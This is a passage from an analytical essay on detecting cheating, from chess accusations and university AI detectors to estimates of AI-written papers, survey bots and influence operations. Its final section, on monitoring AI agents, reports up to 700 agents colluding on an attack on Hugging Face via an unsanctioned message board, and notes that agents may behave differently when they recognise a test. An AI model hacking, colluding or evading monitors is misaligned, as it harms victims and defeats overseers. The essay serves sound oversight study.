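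The panel called this an "in-between situation", in which an accuser has good grounds but the accused is not guilty. Without such a category, people would have to prove cheating before they could safely report it. The panel also refused to distinguish between online and in-person cheating, because both attack the integrity of the sport. That is a reason to treat them as equally serious, but evidence of one does not prove the other. Cheating online takes only a second window, while cheating in a supervised hall requires a hidden device or an accomplice.

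Carlsen had told the panel that he could provide "some concrete evidence" once the lawsuit was over. The panel noted with disappointment that he never did.

### Carlo Metta and move matching in Go

In a 2018 case, officials of an online team competition ruled against the Italian Go player Carlo Metta because his moves so closely matched an engine's choices. They had no device or confession as evidence, and Metta appealed.

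A high match rate means little unless investigators know how often an honest player of the same strength would match the engine in similar positions. Suppose a Go player chooses one of the engine's three favourite moves in 46 of 50 positions. If honest players of that strength do this 80% of the time, the expected number is 40 and the z-score is 2.1. If they do it 65% of the time, the expected number is 32.5 and the z-score is 4.0. The same 46 matches could be ordinary luck or strong evidence of cheating, depending on the honest rate. Regan had estimated these rates for chess, but there were no equivalent estimates for Go.

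### Vladimir Kramnik's public accusations

Kramnik, who had been the target of match-rate statistics in 2006, was the accuser in the case that FIDE decided on 3 July 2026. FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* describes a social media campaign that began in September 2023 and mostly concerned Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he posted a list of twelve top players under that label and added "Enjoy". At other times he published players' statistics and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. FIDE's Fair Play Commission said his targets included children as young as ten.

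The commission found that Kramnik relied mainly on winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings. It consulted Regan, Smerdon and the ratings analyst Jeff Sonas, and used work by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. All the experts agreed that streaks must be interpreted with great care and that Nakamura's were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing beyond normal statistical variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

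Regan, Smerdon and Sonas also objected to the other two measures. Accuracy depends on how difficult the positions are, as the forced moves in Kramnik's own 2006 games showed. A performance rating depends on the opponents' ratings and the player's score, so a single result can change it a great deal. Under the Elo formula, a score of 9 out of 10 gives a performance rating about 380 points above the opponents' average, and 8 out of 10 gives one about 240 points above it, so one more loss lowers the rating by about 140 points. A perfect score has no finite performance rating.

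### How often long winning streaks happen

A long winning streak looks impressive because the chance of winning a particular set of games in a row is small. If a player wins each game with probability 0.9, the chance of winning the next 45 is

0.9⁴⁵ = 0.0087, or about one in 115

But an accuser who searches through a player's history hasn't chosen those 45 games in advance. A run of at least 45 wins begins whenever the player fails to win a game and then wins the next 45. In 10,000 games there are nearly 10,000 places where this could happen, so the expected number of runs is about

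10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 8.7

An honest player who wins 90% of games should therefore have about nine such runs. Leading blitz players can reach totals like 10,000 games online, where a game may last only a few minutes. The result depends heavily on the player's chance of winning:

| Chance of winning each game | Expected runs of 45 or more wins in 10,000 games |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 9 |
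| 95% | 50 |

The choice of opponents also matters. Suppose the player plays half of the 10,000 games in long sessions against weak opponents and wins 97% of them, and plays the other half against stronger opponents and wins 83%. The player still wins 90% overall, but the expected number of runs rises from about nine to about 38, nearly all of them against the weak opponents.

A winning streak does little to separate cheats from honest players. If engine help raised a player's chance of winning each game from 90% to 95%, the player would have more long streaks, but would almost certainly have at least one without help. An investigator would have to count all the streaks and compare the total with the number expected from the ratings. That comparison would still fail if the player's rating was out of date.

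Kramnik replied that he looks for "overperforming streaks", in which a player does better than expected, and not just for long series of wins. Comparing results with expectations could correct for weak opponents, but not for searching through many streaks to find an unusual one. A history of 10,000 games contains about 50 million possible runs of consecutive games. These runs overlap, so they are not 50 million independent tests, but anyone who picks the most striking one still needs to allow for the others. Searching the histories of many players makes the problem worse.

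### The harm that players reported

The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused him serious problems with sleep and concentration, panic attacks and, in June 2024, suicidal thoughts. He also reported losing 68 points from his FIDE rating for rapid chess, a faster form of the game. Kramnik denied that he had accused Navara of cheating and said that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress.

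Three friends of Naroditsky said the accusations had made him worry constantly about his reputation, lose weight and become preoccupied with proving his innocence. He died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context and did not imply that the accusations had caused it. Kramnik denied any connection.

Kramnik described his posts about Naroditsky as mild irony in response to insults. He said he had only wanted an explanation of how an engine on Naroditsky's second monitor could follow the moves of a game automatically. He also argued that publishing accurate statistics is not an accusation and that he was not responsible for how others read them.

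An accused player has no good way to answer such posts. Nobody can prove that they had no help in thousands of past games, and a good result under supervision doesn't show that the earlier games were fair. Kramnik did not disclose his full method, so the players could not check his calculations either.

### FIDE's ruling and the chair's dissent

Three panel members heard the case. They voted separately on eleven charges:

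| Verdict | Vote | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Unanimous | Bullying; failing to be a role model |
| Guilty | Two to one | Disrespect; harassment; psychological abuse; unjustified accusations; reckless or manifestly unfounded cheating accusations; failure to cooperate |
| Not guilty | Two to one | Breaching the duty of integrity; breaching the duty of accountability; causing reputational harm |

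The experts could not prove Kramnik's method unreliable because they had analysed only fragments of it. He had refused to answer the investigators' questions and had not fully disclosed how the method worked. But the majority of the panel held that an accuser needs adequate grounds specific to the player accused, and that an unvalidated method does not provide them. Even if his figures justified a private inquiry, they did not justify naming people in public when FIDE had a confidential way to report suspicions.

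The chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed on five of the eight guilty verdicts. He argued that statistics alone are not an accusation and that Kramnik had meant to prompt investigations. He cited the Carlsen ruling, made by a panel on which he had also served. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, partly because other top grandmasters had complained publicly about cheating in Titled Tuesday and one had said that Naroditsky should be banned.

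Arfa is right that the experts had not refuted a method they had not fully seen, but that doesn't make it reliable enough to cast suspicion on named people. Carlsen also had a confession to rely on, while most of the complaints Arfa listed were about an event or a platform rather than a particular player. Complaints from strong players are weak support anyway, since the accusers in Smerdon's experiment were influenced by their own blunders.

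The panel overstated one point in its unanimous reasoning. It wrote that nobody responsible for other detection systems uses them to publish data about named individuals, but Chess.com had done so in its report on Niemann. Chess.com said it felt compelled to because he had made their private communications public.

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The panel imposed a two-year worldwide ban, with the second year suspended, and twelve months of unpaid service to chess. It decided that its code did not allow both a ban and a fine as main penalties for one offence.

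World Chess reports that Kramnik rejected the decision as a punishment for "raising legitimate concerns". A week after the ruling he appealed within FIDE, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, 2026). By 16 July he had also appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) (Life.ru, *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики*, 2026). The court set a hearing for 4 December 2026. РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) adds that Kramnik is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

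FIDE was also slow to act. Its management board filed the complaint in November 2025, more than two years after the campaign began. By then, Navara had lived with the suspicion for well over a year. The panel's majority thought Naroditsky's death had prompted the filing.

### Students who dispute an accusation

Universities handle many more accusations than chess federations do. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them related to AI. It dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

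About 1,500 of the 6,000 referrals ended without a finding. The number of innocent students could be higher or lower, because some of those cleared may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, and some students the university found guilty may have been honest. Even an investigation that reaches the right result can do harm. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her and had to apply for graduate jobs with an incomplete transcript.

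Adelphi University in New York accused a first-year student of using AI in a history essay that Turnitin had flagged. He denied it and sued. In January 2026 a judge ruled that the decision had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record. A student who couldn't afford a lawyer would probably have had to accept the finding.

The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student over a written exam he took in 2024, and won the dispute that followed. Besides a detector's results, his examiners cited material that the course had not covered and similarities to ChatGPT's answers. He denied using AI in the exam.

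In disputes like these, American courts usually ask whether the university followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its decision. They don't normally decide for themselves who wrote the text. The Adelphi ruling therefore doesn't prove that the student wrote the entire essay, and the Minnesota result doesn't independently prove that the exam answers came from AI.

The kind of evidence still mattered, because a student can't question a detector about its score but can explain where an unusual idea came from or discuss the answer in person. An answer's similarity to a chatbot's also needs to be compared with the similarity among honest students' answers, because honest students who answer the same question from the same textbook will also give similar answers.

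### What a standard of proof requires

A panel must think guilt more likely than not under the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil disputes and at many universities. If everyone it convicted were 51% likely to be guilty, nearly half of its convictions would be wrong. The "comfortable satisfaction" standard lies between this and the criminal standard, and panels generally expect stronger evidence for more serious charges.

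Decision theory offers one way to put a number on comfortable satisfaction. Let p be the probability of guilt, C_fp the cost of punishing an innocent person and C_fn the cost of letting a cheat go free. Punishing carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, while doing nothing carries an expected cost of p × C_fn. Punishing is the better choice only when

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

| Cost of a wrongful punishment, compared with a missed cheat | Minimum probability of guilt |
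|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 90% |
| 99 times as high | 99% |
| 999 times as high | 99.9% |

Regan's reading of comfortable satisfaction as 99% to 99.9% implies that wrongly punishing one player is about 100 to 1,000 times as bad as letting one cheat escape. Suppose a panel accepts a ratio of 99, the low end of that range, and hears 100 cases, each with a 95% probability of guilt. If it punishes everyone, it will punish about five innocent people, which is as bad as letting 5 × 99 = 495 cheats escape. If it punishes no one, about 95 cheats will escape. The panel should therefore punish no one, even though most of the players are guilty.

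The probability of guilt in the formula has to account for the base rate of cheating. If one player in 50 cheats, the evidence must be about 4,900 times as likely under guilt as under innocence to reach a 99% probability of guilt. If one player in 10,000 cheats, it must be about 990,000 times as likely. FIDE therefore requires a higher z-score in person than online when there is no other evidence.

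A less harmful response needs less evidence. If searching an innocent player does 1 unit of harm and missing a cheat does 20, a search is justified once the probability of cheating exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. An arbiter can therefore search a player on a suspicion far too weak to justify a ban. Similarly, a university can ask a student to explain an essay without first concluding that the student cheated, as long as it doesn't treat the conversation as a punishment.

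Chess.com described its removal of Niemann as a decision of this milder kind. It had to decide within days whether it could assure the other players that a $1 million event would be fair. But exclusion from such an event harms a player much more than a search does, and because it came the day after Niemann beat Carlsen, many people could easily take it as a verdict that he had cheated.

The rule can't settle every dispute. Arfa and his colleagues mostly agreed about what Kramnik had posted but disagreed about whether it counted as an accusation, which can't be decided with a probability threshold. A precise threshold also gives little protection if the probability is wrong, for example because an analyst has overlooked a player's rapid improvement.

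### What honest competitors lose when cheats go free

Each undetected cheat also harms other players, most of whom never find out. Suppose a cheat uses an engine to play 150 rating points stronger and faces nine honest opponents with the same official rating as the cheat. Each opponent's expected score is 0.5, but they will score only about 0.3 on average. FIDE multiplies this difference by 10 for top players, so each opponent loses about two rating points, or about 18 in total. The cheat may also win prize money or a qualifying place that would have gone to one of them.

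The loss to honest students is harder to see in coursework. At the University of Reading, the AI-written exam scripts scored about half a grade class higher on average than students' work. If employers or graduate schools compare applicants by their grades, honest students compete against others who did not earn their marks.

These losses can change the threshold considerably. If a wrongful ban does 1,000 units of harm and an undetected cheat does 1 unit of harm to each of 200 honest opponents, C_fn is 200 and the minimum probability of guilt is 1,000 ÷ 1,200, or 83%. If the cheat does 10 units of harm to each opponent, C_fn is 2,000 and the minimum falls to 33%, so the organiser would ban some people who are more likely to be innocent than guilty.

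Few people would accept that result, because a small loss to each of 200 opponents doesn't seem to justify destroying one innocent person's career. So disciplinary panels treat a high standard of proof as a limit on what they may do to an individual, not just as the result of weighing total harm. Honest opponents are then harmed by the cheats whom the panel can't convict.

Unresolved suspicion also harms the suspected player's opponents. Players in Smerdon's experiment did worse when they believed they faced a cheat, whether or not they were right. Niemann's later opponents had to play him without knowing whether the suspicions about his in-person games were true, and if he was innocent, he had no way to prove it to them.

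Organisers can reduce both kinds of error by searching every player or holding the exam in a supervised room. These measures cost money and inconvenience everyone, but they make cheating harder without requiring accusations.

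## Detecting AI influence outside competitions

An arbiter can search a chess player, and an exam board can supply the computer. Nobody has such control over the author of a scientific paper or an anonymous political post, and often no rule forbids the author from using AI.

Detection in competitions relies on five conditions: a rule against help, a reference answer such as an engine's best move, a known baseline for honest play, many observations of each person, and control of the venue. The table shows whether each condition holds in four other settings.

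| Condition | Scientific papers | Online surveys | Job interviews | Political messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against help | Varies; editing is often allowed | Usually | Varies by employer | Rarely |
| Reference answer | No | Only for check questions | Only for technical questions | No |
| Known human baseline | For the literature as a whole, from papers older than ChatGPT | Partly, from people with verified identities | Rarely | No |
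| Many observations per person | For authors who publish often | On panels with long-term accounts | No | If investigators can link the accounts |
| Control of the venue | No | Partly | If in person | Only over accounts on a company's own service |

Online job interviews meet the fewest conditions. An employer hears each candidate for a few hours at most and has no record of how that person usually answers. Some deception also goes beyond help with answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, includes a case study of a deceptive employment scheme involving IT workers. But employers can ask candidates to come in person, as the accountancy bodies did.

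Scientific papers leave excellent records, but much of the AI help they involve is legitimate, for example when researchers write in a second language. An estimate of how many papers used AI is therefore not an estimate of misconduct. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics articles, argues against treating AI-assisted writing mainly as something to detect.

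### Estimating AI use in a whole body of text

A researcher can estimate how much AI writing a collection contains without deciding who wrote any single text. Let a be the share of texts that AI wrote or altered. For any word,

observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts, 5% of AI texts and 1.8% of the sample:

1.8 = (1 − a) × 1 + a × 5

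a = (1.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 20%

This doesn't identify who used AI, and it would be a poor basis for an accusation. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 10 of the 200 AI texts and 8 of the 800 human texts would contain the word. A text with the word would have a 56% chance of being AI-written, and the other 190 AI texts wouldn't contain it.

The method also needs a large sample. With 1,000 texts, the number containing the word could easily be 10 or 26 instead of 18 by chance, which would change the estimate to zero or 40%. With 100,000 texts, the margin of error shrinks to about two percentage points. Researchers combine many words to make better use of the texts they have.

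Finding the two frequencies on the right-hand side of the equation is harder. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews at AI conferences. They gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive and had it write reviews. From the human and AI reviews, they estimated how often human reviewers and the model use each word. They checked the method on artificial mixtures with a known share of AI text, then looked for the value of *a* that made the real reviews most probable.

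Academic papers are harder for a model to imitate than reviews. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which applies the same method to academic writing, notes that a model given only a title produces unrealistic samples with invented results. Its AI texts were therefore generated in two stages.

Liang's group has since extended its estimates for scientific papers to September 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, list the figures:

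| Texts | February 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints, abstracts | 18% | 23% |
| Computer science preprints, introductions | 14% | 20% |
| Nature journals, abstracts | 6% | 9% |
| Nature journals, introductions | 4% | 9% |

These percentages depend on which model the researchers use and what they ask it to write. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, another team applied a similar method to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35%, about twice the figure from Liang's group. In the example above, if 3% of AI texts contained the word instead of 5%, the estimate would double to 40%.

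### Estimates from excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that became unusually common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, much as epidemiologists compare deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They found 379 such words that could appear in a paper on any subject, including "delves" and "potential". They did this without generating any AI text.

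One example is the word "these". Based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts would have contained it in December 2025, but 50% did. If people's own use of the word continued along the old trend, AI must have changed at least 17% of the abstracts.

Holzwarth and colleagues, who include two researchers from the original study, get a higher minimum from the same numbers. The word can't appear in more than 100% of AI-assisted abstracts, so

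a ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25%

They then count papers that contain at least one word from a larger set. If the set is broad enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one of these words, and the minimum will be close to the true share. They applied this method to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers.

| Texts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
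| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The earlier method put AI use in 2024 abstracts at 14%, less than half the new estimate for that year. So anyone who compares that 14% with the new 89% will mistake the change of method and the switch from abstracts to full papers for a rise in AI use.

The 89% includes every paper in which a language model edited any part, so it isn't the share of papers that AI wrote. Longer texts are more likely to count because they offer more opportunities for such edits. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word passages from December 2025, they estimated AI use at 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

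### When people adopt the models' vocabulary

People who read a lot of AI text may start to use the words that are common in it, so those words would become more frequent even in papers written without AI. In the one-word example, if the human frequency had risen from 1% to 1.4%, the true share of AI texts would be 11% rather than 20%.

Holzwarth and colleagues accept this objection and cite evidence that people already copy the models' vocabulary in speech. They also point to writers who now avoid words associated with AI, which would make the estimates too low. They believe both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, but they don't know which of the two is stronger. In a simulation, their method recovered the true share of AI texts to within two percentage points. But the simulated people used words at the same rate before and after AI arrived, so the simulation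 could not test the objection.

The objection matters more for some countries than others. The table uses the published estimates for 2025 to work out how often papers would have contained a word from the set without AI. It then adds two percentage points to that figure to simulate authors picking up a little of the vocabulary.

| Country | Papers with a word from the set | Expected without AI | Estimated AI use | Estimate if people's own use rose by two points |
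|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97% | about 83% | 82% | about 80% |
| UK | 95% | about 93% | 28% | about 0% |

British authors already used these words so often that a tiny change in their habits could explain the whole increase, while a change that small would barely affect the Chinese estimate.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and AI continuations of 100,000 prompts per language to find the words that models overuse, then looks at how their use in the news has changed. Word counts alone can't distinguish a journalist who used AI to write an article from one who learned a word from someone else's article.

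*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a broader criticism that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many authors use AI. Calibrating it would take a large set of recent papers whose authors' AI use is known, and authors often don't disclose it. Holzwarth and colleagues instead compare their estimates with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance in mid-2025. This is reassuring about the general level, but the two percentages needn't match. The survey counted people, while a paper with five authors counts as AI-assisted if any of them used a chatbot.

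### AI respondents in online surveys

Researchers who run online surveys assume that anyone who gives sensible answers is a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent to test this assumption. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that researchers use to remove careless people and simple bots.

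Such checks can now slightly increase the share of AI answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses come from AI and all 50 pass a check that 5% of people fail through carelessness. Removing the failed responses leaves about 902 from people and 50 from AI, so the AI share rises from 5.0% to 5.2%.

Westwood's result shows that an AI respondent can pass, but not how many real surveys contain one. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood's paper mixes up three problems: people who ask a chatbot for help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a commercial survey panel. It says Westwood demonstrated only the second. Panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch check devices and track each account's behaviour over time, so an agent would have to build a believable history.

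One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still a good one. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents other researchers from checking the result. Releasing the code could help people who cheat on surveys for money, so both sides have a reasonable case.

Two attempts to measure the problem gave very different answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one, which Prolific funded. The other, by Zhang and colleagues, appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Amazon's Mechanical Turk had the worst results in both.

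| Study | Respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Under 1% |
| Prolific | 400 responses from Mechanical Turk | About 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verified people | About 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CloudResearch | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | 40% |

The equation for whole bodies of text also works here, with the share of respondents who fail a test in place of a word's frequency. If people on the platforms fail as often as verified people and every AI respondent fails, then the AI share on Prolific is

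a = (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 2) = 4%

The same calculation gives 8% for CloudResearch and 39% for Mechanical Turk. If AI respondents fail only half the time, the figures double to 8%, 17% and 79%.

But the human baseline may be wrong, just as it may be for vocabulary. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated suspicious Mechanical Turk accounts between 2018 and 2023. When his team showed the respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian English name. Video interviews confirmed that people ran such accounts, and that they often had poor English and wanted to earn money. If people like these fail AI tests more often than verified people do, the equation will count some of them as machines. Litman's evidence predates AI agents that can complete surveys well, so it can't show who is behind suspicious accounts now.

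Prolific's low figure has its own weaknesses. Its detection tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 people, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, more than the share of responses it flagged at the 12 companies. The 125 AI surveys came from five systems, and an agent designed to avoid the tool might go undetected. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers test the tool.

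The responses flagged on Mechanical Turk were also poor, whereas chatbots did better than people on most of the study's measures. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author and a Prolific employee, therefore thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but it would mean the tool found few of the capable AI respondents that worry Westwood, either because they were rare or because the tool missed them.

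There is more direct evidence that people get AI help with their own answers. Westwood cites a study in which 34.3% of a 2024 Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that such answers look human even though the model may have shaped the opinion as well as the wording. A test designed to detect AI agents may miss these respondents because a person is still clicking through the survey.

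Westwood suggests returning to student samples and to recruiting people by home address. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), he adds that the technology to verify human participation already exists. Verification would keep out agents and people with several accounts, but a verified person at home can still ask a chatbot what to write.

### Influence campaigns and account records

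On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had stopped two covert political campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators used an invented person, Mia Clark, to run a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

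The style of the published text would have revealed little about either campaign. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the Social Research Center had published more than 60 articles, many with original research. Local employees wrote much of this material, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. An AI-text detector that correctly labelled their articles as human-written would have made the organisation look more trustworthy.

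Editors accepted articles that the Iranian operators had improved with ChatGPT. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, said the AI helped the operators write in language that read as authentic, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Correctly labeling the articles as AI-assisted would not have shown that the journalists were invented, because real journalists use AI too.

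The account records also showed that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. They wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They also asked repeatedly about Politology, a Russian influence network, and the Wagner mercenary group. The internal reports provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

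OpenAI learned from the account records who was behind the campaigns and how they worked, but those records may not have been what first drew its attention. An earlier investigation, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators sampled 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

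Wording provided one clue in that case. An article called the German government the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, where an English speaker would write "traffic-light coalition". That suggested machine translation from a Slavic language, not a chatbot. The account records included the operators' instruction to ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian from their posts.

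Other operators have been just as careless with their prompts. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to draft internal performance reviews for a Chinese influence operation. KEYT reported another case, in which a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT like a diary to record a covert campaign against dissidents.

Account records still contain false statements. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for outside confirmation. For example, it found stories in the Peruvian and Polish press that matched the operators' claim to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI rated the campaign's reach at five on a six-point scale, the highest for any operation it has disrupted. It gave the Iranian articles a four and the Iranian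 social media comments, which attracted little attention, a two.

OpenAI can search only its own records. An operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no account to examine, and one who uses several services leaves only part of the evidence with each. OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, but that count, like Chess.com's count of closures, doesn't show how many the company missed. The count also excludes careful users who never wrote about their work in a prompt.

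Public exposure can harm innocent people here too. The Social Research Center's employees did honest research and had no obvious reason to suspect their employer. Anyone who treated a list of the center's authors as a list of Russian agents would wrongly accuse them.

### Monitoring AI agents for rare misconduct

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its operator may want to know whether it ever does something forbidden, such as breaking into another company's system. In August 2026, The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* reported that up to 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The comparison with cheating below is inferred from the arithmetic, not from tests on agents.

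Rare misconduct creates the same problem as rare cheating. Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day, ten of which involve misconduct, and a monitor catches nine of them. The usefulness of its alarms then depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate per task | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 |

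Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If a task has 500 steps and the check at each step has a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, about 5% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alarm. An e-process could limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole task if the operator knows what harmless behaviour looks like.

Misconduct may also be confined to a single step, just as a chess cheat may get help on only one move. Averaging suspicion scores over 500 steps could hide one forbidden action. Checking the highest score is more likely to reveal it, but the threshold has to account for the number of steps, because one of 500 harmless steps may score high by chance.

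The operator has several advantages over an arbiter. It can record every command an agent issues, whereas a chess organiser can see the moves but not a phone in a player's pocket. It can also plant signals in files that the agent has no reason to open, much as ICML planted phrases in papers. Pausing an agent for review usually does much less harm than banning a person, so the operator can act on weaker evidence.

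The operator can also run the system again from the same starting point, whereas a chess player who repeated a tournament would remember the first one. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, 100 reruns have a 99.4% chance of showing it at least once. If it misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 reruns. A few reruns without misconduct are therefore weak evidence that the first case was a false alarm.

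Copies of the same model also provide many samples from one source, while a university may have only a single essay to examine. Evidence about one copy is relevant to the others if they receive similar instructions and tasks. But rerunning a task may give a different result if a website has changed, other agents were involved the first time, or the agent recognises a test and behaves differently.

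Even full logs may leave out important information. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used an unsanctioned message board, and an operator who records only approved channels could miss such messages. A log may also show what an agent did but not whether it misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. Agents that communicate don't misbehave independently, so one incident could involve hundreds of them at once. A low average rate over many quiet days is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.
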